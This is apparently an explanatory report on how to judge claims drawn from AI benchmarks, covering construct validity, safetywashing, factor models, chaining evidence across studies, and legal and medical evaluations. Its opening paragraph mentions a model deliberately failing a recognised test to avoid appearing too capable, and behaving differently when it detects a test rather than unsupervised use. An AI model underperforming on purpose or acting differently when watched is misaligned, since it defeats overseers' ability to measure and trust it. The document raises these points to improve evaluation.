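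Recognising a test can also affect claims about ability. A model may recall the answer to a published item it recognises, or deliberately fail if it has learned to avoid appearing too capable. Apart from these cases, recognising that a maths problem comes from a test doesn't make it much easier to solve. Evaluators should therefore worry more about recognition when claiming that an agent will behave well without supervision than when claiming that it can solve equations.

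## Testing claims about general abilities such as reasoning

The software firm needs only evidence that benchmark scores predict how much code its programmers will accept. Someone who claims that Model M reasons well needs more than that, because the claim is about what produced the scores.

### What the claim has to specify

To test a claim about reasoning, an evaluator needs to define what reasoning includes and excludes. The evaluator can then use the definition to work out what pattern of scores to expect. Salaudeen and colleagues divide the evidence for construct validity into structural, convergent and discriminant evidence.

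| Evidence | What the evaluator checks | A result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Items group together as the definition predicts, for example into deduction and planning | Deduction items go more closely with vocabulary items than with each other |
| Convergent | The test agrees with other measures of reasoning, such as experts' ratings of a system's arguments | Systems with high scores get poor ratings |
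| Discriminant | The test agrees less with measures of other abilities, such as recall of facts | The test ranks systems just as a trivia quiz does |

A correlation between two reasoning tests (convergent evidence) means little without evidence that they correlate less with tests of other things (discriminant evidence). Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.85 across many systems. If each also correlates at 0.84 with a quiz on historical dates, their agreement gives almost no reason to think they measure reasoning in particular. The two tests should also differ in format. If both are multiple-choice, they may agree because some systems are better than others at eliminating wrong options.

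### When stronger models do better on nearly everything

Discriminant evidence is hard to get for AI systems because more training usually improves a model's scores on most tests at once. Scores on most pairs of tests will then correlate, even when the tests measure different abilities.

A partial correlation shows how much two tests still agree among systems of equal general capability. If r is the correlation between the tests, and a and b are their correlations with a general index, then:

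partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Suppose the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.85 and each correlates at 0.90 with the index. With the index held fixed, their correlation is:

(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.90) / √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

General capability alone would have produced a correlation of 0.81, so only a small part of the agreement could come from something that the two tests share and the index lacks. Even that part may be zero, because with results from 30 independent models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.17 to 0.54. It would take about 90 models to rule out zero.

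The result is also sensitive to the quality of the index. If each test correlated at 0.92 with the index instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be only 0.02. If 5% of the variation in the index were random error, correcting for it would also bring the partial correlation down to about zero. Holding fixed an index made up mostly of reasoning tests would remove too much of the correlation, because it would hold reasoning fixed as well. The evaluator should therefore build the index from a broad range of other tests.

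In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) made a similar adjustment with real scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a common measure of size. The remaining 0.48 is not necessarily evidence of separate abilities, because models of the same size also differ in how much they trained and on what.

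### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

The same problem affects claims that a model has become safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. It ran 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer result.

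| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
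| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that the capability benchmarks they studied had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore raise its scores on those safety benchmarks by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

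The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, in two ways. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. They differ because the Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better.

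These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.40 as low, but with so few models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The difference between ETHICS and the sycophancy test is far too large for chance to explain, but benchmarks near the cut-off may be misclassified.

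A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models do repeat fewer misconceptions, a good TruthfulQA score can support the claim that a model repeats few of them. The score can't show that the developer's safety work was the reason, but comparing the same model before and after the safety training could. Ren and colleagues doubt that people would keep following such rules for using a benchmark, because they have ignored them before. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

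Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Kearns later tried to separate model size from the abilities behind benchmark scores. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, also a later study, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality match their behaviour.

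### Factor models

A partial correlation handles two tests at a time. A factor model looks for the pattern in many tests at once. It assumes that a few unobserved abilities, called factors, produce the scores on all the tests:

score on a test = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. The error term covers whatever affects that test alone, such as confusing instructions. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the tests. If two tests each have a loading of 0.9 on one general factor and share nothing else, the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them, the same amount the partial-correlation formula subtracts.

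Loadings can provide all three kinds of evidence for a construct. If there is a separate reasoning ability, several reasoning tests should load on one factor, and factual recall tests should load on it much less. In an exploratory model, the software groups the tests and the researcher then names the groups. In a confirmatory model, the researcher specifies in advance which tests belong to which factor. A confirmatory model can support a claim more strongly because the prediction can fail.

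Kearns describes two earlier attempts with language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues fitted an exploratory model to 29 systems and identified three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but the model fitted poorly by the usual standards. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried a confirmatory model based on a theory of human abilities on 591 systems. They could not get an acceptable fit with the abilities the theory predicted. The version that did fit had a general factor that underlay every test and accounted for about 66% of the variation.

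Kearns suspects that such a factor mostly reflects model size rather than general intelligence. One AI model can have a hundred times as many parameters as another. People don't differ in this way, so psychologists' factor models don't account for such differences. A factor also describes differences between systems, so finding one doesn't show that any single model contains a corresponding mechanism.

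### Adding model size to a factor model

In Kearns's structured capabilities model, each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of an AI model's parameters and partly on other factors. Each benchmark score then depends on these abilities, plus an error specific to that test. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that accuracy tends to follow as models grow.

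Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. A more recent version, observational scaling laws, condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers that serve as estimates of its abilities, and uses these to predict its results on other tasks. This method has no error term, so quirks of a particular test can end up in the estimates. Ordinary factor models include an error term but don't account for model size.

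Kearns compared the three approaches on 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns suggests that they reflect simple parsing and counting, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps.

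Transforming the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns's thesis credits the inclusion of model size, but a factor model with the transformed scores and no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did improve two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity, which is good evidence that size helps to explain the scores, but other measures of fit became slightly worse.

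To compare the structured capabilities model with scaling laws, Kearns left out one task at a time, used the lowest 80% of scores on that task to learn how it related to the estimated abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 3.56 for a scaling law based on size alone, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for the structured capabilities model. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in average error between these two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. A more sensitive test, which compares the two methods task by task, still gives a p-value of about 0.18.

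The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kearns dropped only models with missing results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. All the tasks were multiple-choice, so the factors may not appear in written answers. The structured capabilities model is a reasonable way to account for model size, but these results don't yet show that its factors are real abilities or that they predict new tasks better than existing methods.

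### Freiesleben's argument for nomological networks

A factor model can show that certain tests go together, but someone still has to say why that group deserves the name "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need a network of expected relations among abilities and tests before they build the benchmark. The argument runs roughly as follows:

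1. People who hear that a model can reason understand the word as they would for a person. They expect the model to handle many kinds of problem and to have related abilities, such as a good memory.
2. A benchmark can support such a claim only if researchers have said what the ability is.
3. The causal account of validity requires the ability to exist inside the model and to cause its scores. Research on the inner workings of language models has found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.
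4. The inferential account avoids this difficulty, but gives little guidance on what an abstract ability is. Kane, its main recent defender, accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.
5. A nomological network defines an ability by its relations to tasks and to other abilities. Researchers can test these relations without settling whether the ability exists inside the model.
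6. Researchers who make claims about the abilities of language models should therefore start from a nomological network.

A supporter of Kane could accept all of this and treat the network as one of the assumptions an evaluator must state and defend. Freiesleben allows that the accounts can complement each other, so the fourth premise is a better reason to supplement the inferential account than to reject it. The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because it assumes that someone can build a suitable network.

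Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. It treats reasoning as a broad ability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Researchers would first build a sound benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check whether this score relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

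The second prediction will probably fail for language models, since stronger models tend to do better on both kinds of test. A network for AI would have to specify which correlations should remain when general capability is held fixed. The human theory may also be the wrong starting point, since Ilić and Gignac could not get a confirmatory model based on it to fit. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may turn out to be different, but argues that the human theory keeps words like "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning.

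When the scores don't fit the network, either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning tests but poorly on working memory, although the theory predicts that the two are correlated. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. This is sensible, but a researcher who can always blame the benchmark or revise the network will never have to give up the claim. Publishing the expected correlations before running the tests would reduce this risk.

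*When benchmark inferences do not compose* replies to Freiesleben that evaluators can check many practical claims without first establishing the ability. Even if a network showed convincingly that M is good at legal reasoning, a law firm still wouldn't know whether M's search tool finds current cases or whether the firm's lawyers would notice M's mistakes. If the firm tests finished memos instead, it can decide whether to use M without settling whether M reasons.

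The reply limits the scope of Freiesleben's conclusion without refuting it, since the conclusion concerns people who do attribute abilities to models. People have most reason to attribute abilities when nobody can test the eventual use. A firm that can test a model on its own work doesn't need a network, but a regulator may have to judge a new model before anyone knows what customers will do with it. The regulator might then use the model's reasoning ability to predict its results on untested tasks, which requires at least the part of a network that relates reasoning to those tasks.

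### Questionnaires that agree with each other but not with behaviour

Jung and colleagues tested how far a network of expected correlations from human psychology holds for language models. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, which ask how strongly the respondent agrees with statements such as "Women are too easily offended." The models' answers correlated in the way that studies of people had suggested they should.

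| Pair of scores | Expected relation | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | Moderately positive | 0.47 |
| Respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) | Weakly to moderately positive | 0.43 |
| Concern for fairness and hostile sexism | Weakly negative | −0.37 |

Jung and colleagues count this as convergent evidence, but it is weak. With 17 models, the 95% interval for each of the three correlations includes zero. The correlations could also have a simpler cause than attitudes, because training a model to reject offensive statements will lower both its sexism and racism scores.

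Jung and colleagues then compared the questionnaire scores of 16 of the models with their behaviour when writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The scores predicted this behaviour poorly. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

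The evidence is strongest for racism, because the gap in quality between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users varied widely across models. On an index of neighbourhood advantages such as income and employment, the gap in favour of white users rose from 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the largest, and from 0.01 to 2.37 in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models tended to give less racist answers to the questionnaire. The smallest models weren't necessarily fairer, since a model that has little information about a city's neighbourhoods and picks almost at random will show no gap. The behavioural test may therefore depend on general capability too.

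The result for sexism is less secure because of how Jung and colleagues scored the letters. They counted words from several lists and treated a model as more sexist if "communal" words, such as "warm" and "caring", appeared more often in letters about women. The published list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man would use either "him" or "his", so grammar alone can make it look more stereotyped. The models' sexism scores in this task also covered only a narrow range, from 1.42 to 1.75, and a restricted range weakens correlations.

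Some of the questionnaire scores were also unreliable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. They also suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safeguards that an ordinary request for a letter does not. They recommend tests that resemble real use but draw on psychological theory to choose what to cover. An employer who wants Model M to write reference letters could ask it for letters about candidates who differ only in gender, then have people compare the letters with names and pronouns hidden.

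## Joining separate studies into one argument

Evidence for a practical claim often comes from several studies that different people ran for different purposes. Suppose a law firm is considering a research tool built on Model M. M answered 90% of the questions correctly on a legal benchmark that supplies the relevant texts with each question. In a separate study, lawyers who reviewed the tool's draft memos caught 99% of the invented citations. From these results, the firm might conclude that reviewed memos will almost always be sound.

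That conclusion doesn't follow, even if both results are correct. The tool might fail to find the most important case on 20% of requests. The benchmark couldn't detect this because it supplied the texts, and the reviewers would miss it because they were looking only for invented citations. A fifth of the memos would then still have a serious defect after review. Brett Reynolds gives this invented example in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* to show that good evidence for each of two steps isn't necessarily good evidence for the two combined. Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit", which checks how far each result extends beyond the cases observed and whether separate results fit together.

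### Describing where each study starts and ends

For every step in an argument, the audit describes the cases someone observed and the cases the conclusion is about. Each description has five fields. Reynolds's main example is an imaginary Ontario employment-law group that wants a tool to draft one-page research memos, which a lawyer then reviews line by line.

| Field | Developer's benchmark | The firm's intended use |
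|---|---|---|
| Object | The base model | The model with a legal database, instructions, a citation checker and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | Questions written under the benchmark's rules | Requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable |
| Conditions | The benchmark supplies the legal texts | The tool has to search the firm's database |
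| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | The final memo has no substantive defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Two steps form a chain only if all five fields match where one step ends and the next begins, or if separate evidence shows that any difference doesn't matter. Here every field differs, yet people could describe both columns as "legal tasks", so the population field should contain a rule for which cases count instead of a label. Saying that the model has "legal reasoning ability" doesn't connect the columns either, because it doesn't specify the cases, working conditions or measured outcome that the next study would start from.

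A small difference in conditions can change a result completely. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. It found that changing only the required answer format could raise a model's success rate on a single case from 0% to 100%. The 51.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients the product will mislead until someone checks that the rate is similar when people type their own questions and get ordinary replies. The re-examination also doesn't show that the product is safe in ordinary conversation.

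### Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free

Companies that sell legal research tools have drawn a similar unsupported conclusion in their advertising. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies' tools search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model along with the user's question. Neither company offered test results showing that this design prevented false answers.

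In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. They publicly registered 202 legal queries before running them, then graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) and Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) each hallucinated on more than 17% of the queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (also Thomson Reuters) on about 33%.

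The advertising and the results differ partly because they concern different outcomes. A citation can lead to a real document, and so be "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense, without supporting the statement attached to it. In a trial query, Lexis+ AI named a real case as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had held. A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed these errors.

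Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations for its main points. A lawyer would notice either, so Reynolds seems mistaken in treating these answers as the kind of omission in the invented example. Magesh and colleagues graded partly correct answers as correct, so an answer that left out an important case could count as accurate. The 17% therefore doesn't include every answer that could mislead a lawyer by leaving something out.

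These rates are also too old to use for current products, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests. But invented and unsupported citations remain a problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without problems. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. An argument that relies on careful human review therefore needs evidence that the review takes place.

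### Medical advice from models alone and with people

A medical chatbot that does well when given a complete case description may do much worse with a member of the public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) measured this difference. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants had to list possible causes and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

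Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with models did, and was better at identifying relevant conditions.

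The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a complete case description the "preformulation gap", which doctors close by asking questions. More was lost afterwards, when many participants gave final answers that left out a relevant condition the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant,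 and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones.

Two tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 medical-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, but their success rates across scenarios had no clear relation to those of real people.

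The three models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining their symptoms, so people with real symptoms using today's chatbots might do much better or worse. The type of user matters too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. That result doesn't show that patients would benefit, and the Oxford result doesn't rule out a benefit for physicians.

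A tool may also improve medical decisions without making patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics of a tool that checked clinicians' notes and suggested corrections. Experts who reviewed a sample of the records gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

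After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated rate of treatment failure was lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore doesn't show that better treatment plans led to better health, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

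### When the studies match but the calculation is wrong

Combining two studies can give a wrong answer even when they match in all five fields. In this invented example, the same reviewers check 1,000 drafts from each of two systems and never introduce new defects.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 10% | 30% |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 40% | 98% |
| Final documents with a defect | 6% | 0.6% |

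Suppose one report gives only the rates of defective drafts from systems A and B, and another gives only the reviewers' overall catch rate. Each system produces 1,000 drafts. Reviewers catch 40 of A's 100 defective drafts and 294 of B's 300, so the overall catch rate is 334 out of 400, or 83.5%. Someone who applied that rate to both systems would predict that 1.65% of A's final documents and 4.95% of B's are defective. The true figures are 6% and 0.6%, so they would choose the wrong system.

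Checking the overall total wouldn't reveal the mistake. The predictions average 3.3% across the two systems, and so do the true figures.

The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(F | S) = Σ P(F | D = d, S) × P(D = d | S)

F means that the final document is defective, S is the system, and D is the state of the draft, either defective or sound. The sum covers both states, but sound drafts add nothing because reviewers introduce no defects. The result is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 for A and 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 for B.

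The mistaken prediction replaced P(F | D = d, S) with P(F | D = d), the chance that a defect survives review without regard to which system produced it. This substitution is valid if reviewers are equally likely to miss a defect from either system. In the example, the ranking of the two systems reverses because A has a third as many defective drafts as B, but reviewers miss A's defects 30 times as often.

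Such differences could easily arise. Reynolds, whose version of the formula uses a benchmark score in place of the system, suggests that high-scoring systems might mostly leave out relevant cases while low-scoring ones invent citations. Reviewers would find the invented citations much more easily than the missing cases. To correct the calculation, an evaluator needs the catch rate for each system or each type of defect. These rates may be available from the reviewers' records, but not from a published total.

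Chanda and colleagues measured a similar difference among their 46 physicians. When a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought that none of the assistant's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the other 23 (34.8%), where they thought that at least one did.

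If these two rates also held for another assistant, and 80% of its wrong answers seemed to have a supporting source, physicians would resist about 46% of the wrong answers. If only 20% seemed to have one, physicians would resist about 81%. These estimates are rough because the researchers did not randomly assign the sources. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although the instructions told them to judge the sources separately.

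The combined estimate also has to include the uncertainty from each study. Suppose one study finds defects in 40 of 200 drafts, and a separate study finds that reviewers miss 4 of 40 defects. Multiplying 20% by 10% gives a predicted defect rate of 2% in final documents. But this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 4 missed defects, and the plausible range is roughly 0.8% to 5%. The true uncertainty is often larger, because studies that use the same test items, graders or related models can share errors.

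### Chains, agreement and replacement

Favourable studies can support a claim in different ways, which people often confuse. In a chain, one study's conclusion is a premise of the next. For example, benchmark scores might predict how many drafts are defective, and the number of defective drafts might predict how many final memos are defective. Studies can also support the same claim independently. For example, a model's benchmark score and an expert panel's ratings might both be evidence that it reasons well. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the experts saw the same problems that the benchmark contains.

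A local study can also replace the chain. If the firm counts the defects in reviewed memos from its own requests, it can decide how to use the tool without relying on the developer's benchmark. But a study of one tool doesn't confirm that benchmark scores predict good memos, however many requests it tests. Confirming that would require comparing several systems.

Reynolds suggests asking whether the final claim would still have support if the earlier study did not exist. If so, the studies probably don't form a chain.

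### The law firm's own study

Reynolds describes a possible local study for the Ontario firm. The firm takes 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice, each from a different client file. Before seeing any memo, two lawyers independently list the authorities that a good answer must cite, then resolve their disagreements. A memo is defective if it omits one of these authorities, contains a citation that can't be traced to a source, or cites a passage that doesn't support the statement it is cited for.

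For each request, the tool writes one memo normally and another after the researchers place irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two memos, and graders who don't know which version they are reading score each memo before and after review.

The firm sets its rule in advance. It will accept a use only if the 95% upper limit for the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains after review. It will reject a use if the 95% lower limit is above 3% or if any such citation remains. Any other result is unresolved. The results below are invented.

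| Requests and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Citations leading nowhere after review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Rejected |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 3 | Rejected |

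With normal search results, review reduced defective termination-clause memos by 97%, but defective reasonable-notice memos by only 65%. The combined reduction was 79%. If the firm had applied this average to each type of request, it would have expected defects in about 4% of the termination-clause memos and 5.5% of the reasonable-notice memos. Both figures are above its 3% limit, so it would have rejected both uses, including the termination-clause memos, which the direct evidence supports.

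The unresolved result narrowly missed the rule, with an upper limit of 3.11%. The same two defects in 208 memos instead of 200 would have met it. The firm can collect more cases with irrelevant search results, but it shouldn't add normal cases to make the estimate more precise, because they don't test the same conditions. None of the 200 memos contained citations that lead nowhere, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

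The evidence supports a claim only about termination-clause requests under the tested set-up and review procedure. If the developer updates the model or the firm changes its database, the firm needs new evidence about the memos, although it can reuse much of the rest, such as its scoring rules. The firm may not notice an update unless the developer announces it. Both need to supply evidence, because the developer knows what changed in the model and only the firm can observe its own requests and reviews.

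Item-level data from the developer would help the firm here too. Reynolds cites data released by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang in 2026, in which models answered benchmark questions with and without irrelevant text. In the typical comparison, the total score changed by 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 6.8 points. A firm worried about irrelevant search results would learn much more from the changes on individual questions than from the change in the total.

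### Whether the audit adds anything to Kane

The obvious objection to the audit is that Kane already requires evaluators to state and defend every assumption between a score and a conclusion. A complete argument for the law firm's tool would have to include the assumptions that the benchmark questions resemble the firm's requests and that reviewers are equally good at catching every system's mistakes.

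Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach can include these assumptions and claims only to make them easier to find. Kane compares an argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that someone must first check whether the links are connected. This check is useful in AI, where a developer may test the model, a software company may test the product, and a customer may test the review procedure, with nobody responsible for the whole argument.

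The audit is therefore a practical addition to Kane's account. Its five fields would quickly expose the gap in the vendors' advertising between a legal database and a true answer. They would help less with systems A and B, where every field matches. An evaluator could reveal the mismatch by describing the outcome more finely, for example by separating omitted cases from invented citations, but someone has to know enough about legal work to suspect that this distinction matters. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use the audit catch more mistakes than those who only follow Kane, and Reynolds recommends such a comparison.

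## Reaching a verdict and deciding whether to buy more evidence

Once the checks are finished, an evaluator has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Someone then has to decide what to do, which also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A company with little evidence that a coding agent can fix its bugs may still sensibly try it, because a bad fix would do almost no harm. But a hospital may reject a tool despite good evidence that it is 95% accurate, because the other 5% of answers could kill patients.

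### Three verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | What the evaluator may write |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence covers the system, tasks, conditions and level of performance in the claim | The claim itself, with the date and margin of error |
| Supported if narrowed | The evidence is sound but covers less than the claim does | Only the narrower claim, written out in full |
| Not supported | The evidence is missing, too weak or contrary | What is missing, or which result contradicts the claim |

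A claim that is "not supported" isn't necessarily false. The law firm in the previous section distinguished uses that its study rejected from those it left unresolved, and an evaluator should record the same difference. More evidence may support a claim that nobody has tested, but it is unlikely to support one that a good test has contradicted.

The middle verdict is easy to misuse. If the evaluator writes "supported, with caveats", most readers will remember the original claim and forget the caveats. And if the narrower claim no longer answers the question someone asked, the evaluator should conclude that the original claim is not supported.

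### Five steps to a decision

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend five steps for turning evidence about validity into a decision:

1. Define the risk tolerance. At the outset, each party with a stake in the decision states how much remaining risk it will accept.
2. Define the scope of the claim. The assessors mark where the evidence is weak, moderate or strong, and list unresolved risks and unknowns.
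3. Weight the evidence by the possible harm. A claim about reasoning needs strict conditions and independent replication if it will guide medical triage, but much less if it concerns a puzzle game.
4. Review the claim collectively. Developers, subject experts, the people responsible for the risk and outside auditors examine it together.
5. Publish the decision and the reasons for it, and name someone to carry out any remaining work.

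The published decision takes one of three forms: the evidence fully satisfies the organisation's risk tolerance; specific gaps remain, but the organisation has safeguards and a schedule for re-evaluation; or the evidence is inadequate and someone has to collect more. The same claim and evidence can therefore lead one organisation to go ahead and another to stop.

An organisation could use the option with safeguards to approve almost anything, since it can always promise to re-evaluate the system later. To prevent this, it should state in its decision what happens if the re-evaluation date passes without new evidence. The simplest rule is that permission to use the system then ends.

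### A complete record

The record below is for an invented payroll company. The company is considering using an agent, K, to fix bugs in the Java software that calculates wages for its clients' employees. K's changes would go live after automated tests, without a programmer reading them.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims to judge | The seller's: "K fixes three out of four software bugs." The company's: "K can fix bugs in our payroll software without a programmer checking its changes." |
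| System and period | Version 3 of K, running the September release of Model M. The record lapses after six months, or earlier if either one changes. |
| Risk tolerance, set before anyone looked up the scores | K must fix at least half of the bugs, and at most 1 change in 100 may cause a serious fault. |
| Possible harm | Late or wrong wages for clients' employees |
| Published result | K solved 228 of 300 benchmark tasks (76%) on the first attempt, including 24 of 40 in Java (60%). |
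| Quality of the scores | Strong. An audit found faults in nine tasks, none of them in Java, and all the tasks are newer than M's training data. |
| Coverage | Moderate. The Java tasks resemble the company's bugs, but with only 40 of them, K's success rate in Java could be anywhere from 45% to 74%. |
| Prediction | Weak. The benchmark does not record serious faults elsewhere in the software, and no study compares its scores with faults in working systems. |
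| Conditions | Strong. The test used the same tools and spending limit as the company would. |
| General abilities | Not needed, because neither claim is about an ability such as reasoning |
| Verdict on the seller's claim | Supported if narrowed to tasks like those in the benchmark |
| Verdict on the company's claim | Not supported. Nobody has measured how often K's changes cause serious faults. |
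| Disagreement | One of the four reviewers rated coverage as weak. |
| Sentence the company may publish | "In September 2026, version 3 of K solved 228 of 300 public bug-fixing tasks on its first attempt, including 24 of 40 in Java. We have not tested it on our payroll software." |
| Sentence it may not publish | "Independent tests show that K can maintain our payroll software." |
| Decision | K's changes will not go live unread. By 15 January, the head of engineering will decide whether to pay for a trial. |

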